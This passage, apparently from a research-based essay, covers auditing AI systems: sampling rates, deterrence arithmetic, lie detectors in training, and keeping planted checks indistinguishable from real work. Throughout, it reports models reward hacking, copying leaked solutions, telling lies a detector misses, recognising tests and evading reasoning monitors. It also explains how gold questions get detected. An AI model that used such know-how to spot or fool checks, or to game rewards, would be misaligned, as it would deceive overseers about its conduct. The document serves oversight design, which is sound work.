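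Most of the work reviewed in a random sample is good, so an overseer may prefer to sample by risk. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The paper reports that the system's overall agreement with human readers was 88%, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An auditing program that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories. It needed fewer reviews to establish that the system fell short than any other method except one that was given the weak categories from the start.

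Sampling by risk distorts the estimate of the overall fault rate unless the overseer corrects for it. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. The overseer reviews all 100 and finds 30 faults, then reviews 90 of the other 900 at random and finds 3. Each of those 3 represents about ten faults among the unflagged outputs, so the best estimate is 60 faults in total, or 6%. The raw figure, 33 faults in 190 reviews, is 17%. The random reviews also show that the monitor missed about half of the faults, which the overseer could not have learned from the flagged outputs alone.

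The reviewer should reach a verdict before reading the system's own account of its work. Epoch AI's two models left their repeated training runs out of their write-ups or barely mentioned them, and a reviewer who began with the write-ups would have had less idea where to look. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes a two-phase review in which an auditing agent first read each trial blind, so that the classification could not shape its first reading. The agent then saw the classification, reread the reasons stated in the trial, and recorded a separate judgement on whether the classification was correct. Only one auditor read each trial, however, so the results don't show whether two auditors would have agreed.

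*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) used more reviewers. Two checked an AI agent's analyses of 40 software systems without seeing each other's labels, and a third settled every disagreement after reading both sets of reasons. For the two largest steps, they checked a random sample of up to 40 items per system. The third reviewer resolved 604 disagreements out of 17,428 judgements. This high agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers read carefully, because most of the analyses were correct and two reviewers who approved everything would have agreed every time. An overseer can test whether reviewers are reading carefully by adding a few known faults to the items they check.

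The overseer should also decide beforehand what a fault will trigger, such as a review of the 20 most similar outputs. Otherwise, the overseer may be tempted to treat each fault as an isolated mistake.

### How many reviews are enough

The calculation for a clean record on blanks also gives the chance of catching a fault. If a share *f* of outputs is faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault, *n* independent reviews will catch at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

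| True fault rate | 10 reviews | 100 reviews | 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An overseer who reviews 100 outputs will probably find at least one fault if 2% of outputs are faulty, but has only a 9.5% chance of finding one if 0.1% are. The overseer would need to review about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance at that lower rate.

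Reviewers also miss faults. If a reviewer recognises a fault with probability *d*, *fd* replaces *f* in the formula. With a 2% fault rate and a reviewer who notices half of the faults, the chance that 100 reviews catch at least one falls from 87% to 63%. If the reviewer can't recognise a fault at all, *d* is zero and no number of reviews will catch it. The 3/*n* bound for a clean record has the same limitation.

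Finding one fault proves that faults exist but gives little information about how common they are. If 100 random reviews find two faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true fault rate is about 0.2% to 7%.

### When cheating stops paying

Even if spot checks miss most faults, the chance of a review may change how the system behaves. Suppose a model can either do a task honestly or use an exploit to get the reward without doing the work. Honest work earns *H* on average, and an undetected exploit earns *E*. The overseer reviews a share *p* of the outputs, and a review detects an exploit with probability *d*. If an exploit is detected, the model receives a penalty *L* instead of the reward.

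The chance of catching a given exploit is *pd*. The model therefore earns *E* with probability 1 − *pd* and loses *L* with probability *pd*, so exploiting stops paying when

(1 − *pd*)*E* − *pdL* < *H*.

Rearranging gives *L* > (*E* − *H*)/(*pd*) − *E*. The first term is what the model gains by cheating, divided by the chance of being caught. *E* is subtracted because a model that is caught also loses the exploit's reward.

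If *E* = 1, *H* = 0.7, *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8, the chance of catching an exploit is 4% and the gain from cheating is 0.3. The penalty *L* must therefore exceed 0.3/0.04 − 1 = 6.5, which is 6.5 times the reward for a successful exploit. With the other values unchanged, the required penalty depends on the share of outputs reviewed.

| Share of outputs reviewed | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 36.5 |
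| 5% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 2.75 |
| 20% | 0.875 |
| 37.5% | 0 |

Above 37.5%, taking away the reward is enough. Below that, the overseer needs more reviews, better reviews or a harsher penalty. Raising *H* also helps because it makes honesty a better alternative. One way to do this is to reward a model for reporting that it could not finish.

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed this way of thinking about crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that solves problems and a second model that audits the answers. The paper's condition for the first model looks a little different but gives the same threshold of 6.5 in the example above.

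In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the auditor also responds to incentives, gaining reward for catching a bad answer and losing some for each audit. If a catch earns ten times what an audit loses, and false alerts lose it nothing, auditing stops being worthwhile once more than 90% of the answers are good. At the balance point between the two models, the share of good answers depends on the auditor's rewards, not on the penalty for the model that solves the problems. A harsher penalty only lets the auditor check less often. The two models may not settle at that point during training, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards as both models change.

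Human reviewers may respond like a dog searching one empty car after another. Someone who reads hundreds of sound reports in a row has little reason to keep reading closely. An overseer can avoid part of the problem by setting the review rate in advance and keeping to it whatever the recent results. The known faults included among the reports help with the rest by giving reviewers something to find.

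Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model writing code. The method reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. When they trained only the model that solved the problems, it learned to abstain from almost everything. If a model can decline a task, penalties that also fall on honest mistakes increase its incentive to decline.

### Why a huge penalty may teach little

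By the arithmetic above, an overseer could review one output in a thousand and make up for the low rate with an enormous penalty. A person who understood the odds might be deterred, but a model in training learns from the rewards it actually receives. With a 4% chance of detection, 24 out of 25 exploits earn more than honest work. A run of 50 exploits has a 13% chance of going entirely undetected, in which case training will have strengthened the habit every time.

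Many training methods also limit the effect of a penalty. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and often divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. An extreme penalty increases the standard deviation, so dividing by it cancels most of the penalty's effect.

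Suppose a group has eight answers. Four are honest and earn 0.7 each, three are undetected exploits that earn 1 each, and one is an exploit that the reviewer caught.

| Penalty *L* | Advantage of the caught exploit | Advantage of each undetected exploit | Advantage of each honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.21 | +0.84 | −0.08 |
| 6.5 | −2.47 | +0.42 | +0.30 |
| 650 | −2.47 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

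Making the penalty a hundred times larger has almost no effect on the caught exploit, but it removes the difference between the honest answers and the undetected exploits, so training encourages both equally. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that, in a group of *K* answers, the advantage of a single heavily penalised answer can never fall below −(*K* − 1)/√*K*, which is −2.47 for a group of eight.

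They also tried such penalties in training, on arithmetic puzzles where a model could cheat by changing the target number. One method audited a random 28% of the passing answers and raised the penalty from 0.8 to 5.94 to make up for the exploits it did not check. This reduced cheating, but the model's accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with a method that used the smaller penalty and chose more carefully which answers to audit.

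### Harm that a later review cannot undo

Spot checks work best when each fault does little damage and the same kind of fault recurs. Suppose a customer-service system issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets 2% of them wrong, by $20 each. The errors cost $4,000 a month, and reviewing 100 refunds will probably catch at least one. The company can then look for the cause, correct it, and recover some of the money.

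Suppose that one action in 10,000 deletes a company's only copy of its records. If the overseer reviews 5% of actions and recognises the problem 80% of the time, the overseer has a 96% chance of missing the deletion. In the other 4% of cases, the overseer finds out after the records are gone.

Deterrence is also weaker here. If an exploit is worth 100 to the system instead of 1, the penalty in the earlier example has to rise from 6.5 to almost 2,400. A penalty that large may have no more effect on training than a moderate one, and the prospect of later training may not deter a system that will already have achieved its goal. Training also can't rely on repetition if the action happens only once. The overseer should identify irreversible actions, have someone approve each one beforehand, and check a random sample of the rest.

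### Checking systems against each other

When expert reviews are scarce, an overseer can have several people or models judge the same work and reward them for agreeing. Economists have developed more sophisticated versions of this, called peer prediction, in which a participant's reward depends on how its report relates to the reports of others. They design the rewards so that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is honest.

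Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied the problem for students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar. If all the students grade by length, their grades agree perfectly without anyone reading the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that for any peer-prediction scheme that works without knowing the statistics of the students' judgements, there are situations in which every student is better off coordinating on an easy cue such as length.

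In their alternative, a teaching assistant also grades the essay with probability *p*, and the student's reward then depends on agreement with that grade. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. Let *c* be the effort of reading carefully, measured in units of reward, and *g* be how much more a careful student earns than a careless one when the assistant checks. Careful reading is worthwhile for the student when *pg* exceeds *c*, so the minimum rate of checking is *c*/*g*. If *c* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, the assistant has to check 20% of essays.

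Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer-prediction scheme of this kind that they knew of, using the scheme to reward students on unchecked essays requires more checks than giving them a fixed reward. Under peer prediction, a student who starts reading carefully while everyone else grades by length loses the reward for agreeing with them, and the checks have to make up for that loss. A fixed reward avoids this loss, and each student's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

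The proof assumes that the teacher can make rewards as large as necessary at no cost, as with marks or points, and that the assistant's grades are unbiased. Its standard for peer prediction is also demanding, since honesty must leave everyone at least as well off as any other stable pattern of behaviour.

More recent results on peer prediction for language models are more encouraging. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) gives a model's answer a high score if it helps another model, the "expert", predict what a third model will answer. Retraining with these scores restored most of the lost truthfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to deceive, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. In other tests, language models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times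 their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

These results are useful where nobody can check any of the answers. But the method's guarantee of honesty assumes that each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. Gao and colleagues object that participants usually have other things they could report. Language models also learn from much of the same text and may share the same misconceptions, in which case one model's answer predicts another's very well. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of models can tolerate differences in what the models believe, but that is a separate problem from shared misconceptions. An overseer still has to check some of the answers independently to find out whether the models agree because they are right.

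### Sending suspicious answers to expensive reviewers

An overseer can use a cheap detector to choose which answers an expert reviews, instead of reviewing a random sample. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their detector reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and was trained on examples labelled as true or deceptive. Flagged answers go to an expensive reviewer, who rejects lies. The rest go to a cheap reviewer, who tends to prefer a pleasant lie to an awkward truth.

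The experiment simulated both reviewers. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A truthful answer scored 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3*t* on average, so lying earns less than telling the truth when *t* is above one-third. Yet when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers. They had learned to tell the lies it missed. The detection chance *d* in the deterrence formula is an average over the lies that existed when someone measured it, and training can change which lies the model tells.

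When the detector caught more than 90% of lies, the models became mostly honest. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also helped, as did direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on existing pairs of answers, which gives it less opportunity to discover which lies the detector misses. With realistic detectors, DPO kept the rate of lying below 25%.

A model can't learn to avoid being selected for random review, but random review becomes inefficient when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave compare it with review directed by a lie detector, using 120,000 answers. Suppose 10% are lies, and a detector trained on 300 examples of lies catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers. Experts must label 3,000 answers to find the 300 examples, and another 15,000 to review everything the detector flags. If they instead labeled 18,000 answers at random,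 they would cover 15% of the total, and the average reward for a lie would still be 1.55, higher than for the truth. (The paper prints 1.475, but its own formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, the average reward for a lie is −0.4, provided that the model does not learn to fool the detector.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the work on models with up to 405 billion parameters. A larger model is easier for a detector to read but may also be better at exploiting the reviewers' weaknesses, so it was unclear whether the method would still work. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the largest, which is still one answer in seven. Rejecting every flagged answer during training, instead of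 using the expensive reviewers, worked about as well.

The method depends on training the detector on the right examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues took detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements and set them to catch 90% of the lies in the original task.

| Model | Honest answers flagged, detector trained on the same task | Honest answers flagged, detector trained on other data |
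|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

For 100,000 honest Llama answers, unnecessary expert reviews could rise from 300 to 14,000. For Qwen, there would be at least 43,000, and the detector would save little. Training the detector on text by other models caused a similar problem. When set to catch nearly all lies, such a detector flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers.

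An overseer who adopts this approach therefore needs a fresh random sample of the real work to measure both false alerts and missed lies. The detector's task in the experiments was also unusually clear, because every lie contradicted information in the conversation and a careful reader could have caught it. Lies about things the reviewer cannot see are harder to detect and more important.

### Auditing while the model learns

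Li and colleagues looked for a better way to choose which answers to audit. In their programming task, a model could pass by supplying its own testing function, but the full set of tests would reveal the cheating. They took a model that cheated in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps, during which they could run the full tests on a third of the answers that passed.

Random audits failed to stop the model from cheating in 36% to 56% of its answers by the end, depending on whether the researchers selected single answers or whole groups. The deterrence condition suggests one reason. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, cheating earned about 1.5 on average. Honest work earns more than that only if the model can solve the problem more than about a third of the time, so cheating still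 earned more on the hard problems.

Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups in which the fewest answers had passed. An undetected cheat also has the largest effect on training in those groups, because a passing answer stands out more when few others pass. In a group of 16, its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. With the same penalty, this method almost eliminated cheating within about ten steps and used about half as many full tests as random auditing.

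The size of the penalty mattered too. When a detected cheat earned 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, auditing these groups was no better than auditing random ones. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, that penalty gives all the answers the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A reward of −2.5 puts detected cheats as far below the failures as they had been above them, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it.

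A full set of tests shows clearly whether an answer works, but finding out how a model reached that answer can mean reading a very long record. The technology company Xiaomi had this problem when it trained its latest models on coding tasks. Each training step produced about 25,000 answers, averaging more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how some models obtained a published solution instead of working one out. One model, asked to fix a fault in a program called pytest, considered looking for a more recent fix, installed a newer version and read its code.

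Before training, Xiaomi had an AI agent search the tasks for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, and fixed them until the agent could find no more. During training, the company regularly audited the records of the models' work and closed the further gaps it found, because a model that is still learning can discover shortcuts nobody found beforehand. For many of the coding tasks, another model also compared all the answers to the same problem, inspected the code and could run tests. If it confirmed that an answer relied on a leaked solution, that answer received zero reward.

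Xiaomi imposed no extra penalty for copying, which the deterrence condition allows if the chance of detection is high enough. It also had a reason to avoid one. Xiaomi warns in its report that too much negative pressure in training can make a model's output increasingly random. The share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training for both of its models, but this includes only the cheating that the auditing model could confirm.

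### Fewer and more expensive reviews

Experts could judge most of what current systems produce if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many outputs to spend that long on each. An overseer with a fixed budget has to decide how much time to give each review, and the usual practice of collecting many quick judgements may be a poor choice.

Suppose the budget is 100 hours for 1,000 reports, of which 2% contain a subtle fault. A reviewer notices such a fault 5% of the time in a six-minute review and 80% of the time in a one-hour review. The overseer can spend six minutes on every report and expect to find 1 of the 20 faults, or spend an hour on each of 100 reports and expect to find 1.6. The longer reviews also deter better, because they raise the chance of catching a given fault, *pd*, from 5% to 8%. In the earlier example, this lowers the required penalty from 5 to 2.75.

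The difference is larger if the verdicts also train the model. The quick reviews approve 19 faulty reports, and training then rewards the faults in all of them. The thorough reviews approve 0.4 faulty reports on average, and the other 900 reports don't affect training if the overseer leaves them out.

How long a reviewer should spend on each report depends on how quickly their accuracy improves with time. If a fault is obvious within a minute, many quick reviews will find more faults than a few hour-long ones, and will measure the fault rate more precisely. An overseer can test this by giving reviewers known faults under different time limits. For finding faults, doubling the time per review is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the share of faults reviewers notice.

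If better models need fewer examples to learn from, overseers can put more time and money into reviewing each example. But these models may also need fewer examples to learn which faults reviewers miss, a possibility that Cundy and Gleave raise for lie detectors. A review that takes a week may also come too late, after training has already changed the model.

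## Keeping planted checks indistinguishable from ordinary work

A planted item shows how a worker behaves on ordinary jobs only if the worker treats it like any other job. A worker can treat the two differently without intending to deceive. For example, a rat that has learned where food comes from will search harder there.

### Rats on hoed ground

APOPO's rats often search ground that a brush-cutting machine or an armoured tiller has stripped of plants, but they earn their food on grassy practice fields. Mahoney and colleagues tested whether that difference matters in a 2014 experiment. Each working day, trained rats searched two 100-square-metre plots, one after the other, and correct scratches earned food only in the second. Both plots were grassy in one phase, while in the other, staff hoed the unrewarded plot down to bare soil.

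| | Both plots grassy | Unrewarded plot hoed |
|---|---|---|
| Rats that kept their accuracy without food | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Test days before the other rats declined | 48 | 18, 21 and 26 |

The rats found nearly every mine in hoed ground while correct scratches there still earned food, so hoeing did not make the mines harder to smell. Their behaviour changed because hoed ground became a visible sign that food would not follow. One of the five rats died before the experiment ended.

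The same rats did the hoed phase second, so some of the decline may have come from their longer experience of unrewarded plots. The unrewarded plot also always came first, which gave the rats a cue even when both plots were grassy. Four of the five rats didn't act on this cue, so the look or feel of the ground seems to have been a much stronger cue than the order.

A trainer could easily have missed the problem. At five working days a week, the decline took about four to five weeks to appear, so a two-week trial would not have detected it. The rats kept finding mines in the rewarded plots, and their false alerts did not change. Once scratches on hoed ground earned food again, two rats recovered within two days, and the third took ten.

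Dogs can make finer distinctions, and theirs may last longer. The explosives dogs that lost interest in an always-empty path did not regain it when researchers began hiding one target there every fourth day. Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, also tried that schedule on a new path that closely resembled the empty one. The dogs searched harder there and found more. They had learned that one particular path was empty, not that explosives had become rare.

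Gazit and colleagues then hid an explosive on the formerly empty path every day for 12 days, and the dogs still did not search it with their normal motivation. The dogs in the two-room study recovered in a single session, so the effect does not always last this long. But it is safer to start planting checks before the worker learns that a place is never checked.

### How recognition changes the measured rate

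Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of its ordinary work. It recognises 80% of the planted items and makes no errors on those. It errs on the other 20% at its usual rate of 10%, so the overseer measures an error rate of 2%.

If *e* is the error rate on ordinary work and *u* is the share of planted items that the system fails to recognise, the measured error rate is *ue*. This is the worst case, because it assumes the system makes no errors on the items it recognises.

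A clean record is also weaker evidence if the system recognised some of the planted items. A system that makes no errors on 100 planted items seems to have an error rate below 3%, at 95% confidence. If it recognised 80 of them, only the other 20 count as evidence about ordinary work, and the upper bound rises to 14%.

Comparisons between systems can come out backwards.

| | Error rate on ordinary work | Planted items recognised | Measured error rate |
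|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| System B | 4% | 10% | 3.6% |

An overseer who trusted the measured rates would choose System A, which makes two and a half times as many errors. Comparing successive versions of one model can mislead in the same way. If the true error rate stays at 10% while the share of planted checks the model recognizes rises from 50% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the developer may report that the model has improved.

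### Three measures of evaluation awareness

To use the formula, an overseer needs to know how many tests the model recognises. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this in three ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing it, and for what they call metagaming, meaning reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will score the answer.

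| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model states in its reasoning that it is in a test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about the oversight process | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The last two rows cover only tests of conduct, such as impossible coding tasks and scenarios that give the model a chance to scheme. In tests of ability, the researchers found no statements of awareness, although the separate copy recognised those tests just as easily. The copy mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

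The true share of recognised tests probably lies between the first two measures. Counting the tests a model mentions recognising gives a minimum, because it can recognise others without saying so. The separate copy had the whole transcript and a direct question, so its score may overstate what a model notices while working. The measured error rate would be at least 73% of the true rate if GPT-5.2 recognised only the tests it mentioned (at most 26.8%), but could be as little as 1% of the true rate if it recognised 98.9%. That range is too wide to use for correcting the measured rate, so the overseer has to make the tests harder to recognise.

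The separate copy also classified about one real conversation in 19 as a test, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Such mistakes would do little to protect an overseer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are planted, and a system flags 99 of them along with 5.38% of the other 9,900. Only 99 of its 632 flags, about 16%, are correct. But the system could still pass nearly every check by behaving well on those 632 tasks, and misbehave on the other 9,368.

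### Starting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues built their tests from real traffic so that the new model would be less likely to recognise them. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often it would occur after the new model's release, and OpenAI later ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. An overseer can use the same approach to make planted items look ordinary, although these tests are not known-answer tasks, because nobody knows the right reply in advance.

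The simulation's rates on all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Traditional tests of conduct had produced statements of awareness at 67 to 1,489 times the rate in real traffic.

When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly forecast the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI also has a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covering only some of the 20 kinds. On that subset, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

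Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no more accurate on average. Assuming no change works well when most rates barely move. Where rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to conversations from its own release. The conversations now matched, so any remaining difference had to come from how they ran the model, which turned out to be the main source of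 the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect their software differed from the live service's, and have since fixed this.

Low evaluation awareness does not prove that a test measures ordinary behaviour. Even a model that does not detect the test may behave differently because a tool works differently in the test.

Models that work as agents are particularly hard to test realistically, because one job may involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites outside the conversation. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it damages them, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results. They tested this on records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave a judging model a real ending and a simulated one and had it pick the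 real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original results, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past results and read-only access to the network, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had refined the simulation against this judge, and a different one might still find flaws.

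### Cues from the task and from the environment

In the UK AI Security Institute's work on sabotage, Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't write like a real one, from cues in the task itself, such as a request to make a successor model less protective of itself. This distinction helps to explain which cues an overseer can remove.

To separate them, the researchers took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran the same tasks through their test software. The tasks now matched, and only the environment differed. They showed models one real transcript and one simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most were right less than half the time. (A score well below 50% isn't reassuring in itself, because a model that is consistently wrong has noticed a difference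 and could learn to reverse its answer.)

The scenarios that offered a chance of sabotage were still recognisable in the same software. The models' stated reasons were often that the situation was more sensitive, or the stakes higher, than in the real records. Better software had removed most of the environmental cues but could not make a suspicious task look ordinary.

Souly and colleagues argue that cues from the task need not invalidate a test. If a real request to retrain a successor would look just as suspicious, the model would suspect a test then too and behave the same way. The test would therefore still predict what the model will do, although for a reason the overseer may not like. The argument depends on the model having no other way to tell the two situations apart. It also weakens as such work becomes routine, because a model that has often done it for real has less reason to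 suspect a test.

The researchers also counted how often models mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before acting, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but this result means little because the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. The method can also hide suspicion, because the model running the scenario could rewind the conversation when the tested model voiced doubts, and might stop at a version where the doubts remained but were less obvious. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor with current models.

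The problem persists in newer models. According to Forkast, a news site, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. If the model behaved perfectly in those samples, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 59% of the true rate, or less if it recognised other tests without saying so. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered together with the findings on awareness.

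GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests or both, and the overall results don't show which.

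### Recognition through repetition

A planted check can look exactly like ordinary work and still be recognizable because it turns up too often. This happens in crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people online to label data. The companies mix in "gold questions" whose answers they already know.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed an attack that detects gold questions without considering their content. Each participating worker installs a browser plug-in that reduces every question to a short code, with similar codes for similar questions, and sends the code to a shared server. The server counts how often each question has appeared. Gold questions come from a small pool used for every worker, so their counts rise faster, and the plug-in warns workers when one appears.

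A typical job might have 2,000 ordinary questions, each shown to three workers, and 100 gold questions. Suppose each worker answers an opening quiz of 10 gold questions and then three pages, each with nine ordinary questions and one gold question. Each worker then answers 27 ordinary questions and 13 gold ones, so the job needs about 222 workers to collect its 6,000 ordinary answers. The average gold question will appear about 29 times, compared with three times for each ordinary question.

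Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on the records of two real jobs in which the gold questions had the same design as the others. In the first job, workers could have skipped about half the questions and stayed above the 70% accuracy they needed to keep working. In some versions of the second, they could have skipped four-fifths. These figures assume every worker takes part. If only a tenth did, they would save almost no time.

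Real workers were more conscientious than the simulated ones. In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), 244 people classified product reviews, some with a plug-in that correctly marked every gold question. Those with the plug-in spent more time on the marked questions but did not do worse on the others, and overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. They knew that the plug-in came from the people who had set the task, which may have discouraged them from abusing it. Even so, an overseer should not assume that every worker who recognises a check will exploit it. The overseer has to measure how much behaviour changes as well as how often workers recognise checks.

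In the follow-up, the researchers also tried serving whichever gold question had appeared least often, but this defence made no significant difference. In the example above, workers see gold questions 2,886 times in total, so even if the 100 items are used equally, each appears about 29 times. Only a larger pool or fewer gold questions per worker would reduce that average. A larger pool is expensive, as the researchers estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job.

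Ordinary work for an AI system rarely repeats exactly, so a planted item may stand out the second time it appears. A model with no memory between jobs can't notice the repeat, but an agent might if it keeps notes or shares a workspace with other agents. The next version of a model might also recognize the item if its developer trains it on old transcripts that include it.

### Making items harder to recognise

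The best source of realistic items is work that the system has already done. When an expert spends a day on a spot check and reaches a firm verdict, the original request becomes a task with a known answer, complete with its typing errors and missing context. The overseer can then give the request to a new version of the model, provided that the old transcript has not entered its training data. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a similar approach, in which experts validate selected answers during a job instead of writing all the gold questions beforehand. A pool built from spot checks will contain too few of the cases on which experts can't agree, so good results on it are weak evidence of how the model handles such cases.

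Testers without access to private records can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to release in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. That loss of accuracy is tolerable for testers who would otherwise have to invent the conversations.

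The format and timing have to match as well. In the crowdsourcing jobs, every page had one gold question, so a worker could relax for the rest of the page after finding it. An overseer should insert test items at random times, through the same software and accounts as real requests, and have the supposed user answer questions as a customer would. Sometimes it is easier to make the ordinary work match the tests. If the tests all ask for a file called "solution.py", the overseer can ask for the same file name in real jobs, just as a trainer could hoe the rewarded plots too.

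The overseer should then check whether anything can still pick out the planted items. One way is to show a model 100 pairs, each with one planted item and one real one, and ask which is planted. A model that is guessing will usually get 40 to 60 right. A simple classifier trained on details such as length, time of arrival and file names may catch differences that a model reading the text would overlook. The overseer can also question the system that did the work, as Souly and colleagues did by loading a finished transcript and asking whether it came from a test. The overseer should compare the system's answers about planted items with its answers about real work, because some models will call almost anything a test.

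An overseer who keeps rewriting planted checks until a detector stops flagging them may only have learned to fool that detector. Testing the finished checks with a second detector that wasn't used in designing them guards against this.

The detector's verdicts can also help interpret the results. Suppose a model makes no errors on the 80 planted items it labels as tests and two errors on the 20 it takes for real work. Its overall error rate is 2%, but the 10% rate on the items it took for real work is a better guide to how it performs on real work. With only 20 such items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, and the overseer should check whether those 20 were harder than the rest.

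Finally, the overseer should retire items once a system has seen them. For the organisation that produces 1,000 reports a month, planting 2% of the work would take 20 new items a month, or 240 a year. Software can help produce them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a way to generate new gold questions from data people have already labelled, with manual audits to decide on the changes. Changing a few names and numbers won't be enough, because the crowdsourcing plug-in was designed to group questions that differ only slightly.

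Retiring items makes it harder to compare results over time, since a score may fall because this month's items are harder. Drawing each month's items at random from one large pool keeps the average difficulty roughly constant without repeating any items.

### Situations that are unusual by nature

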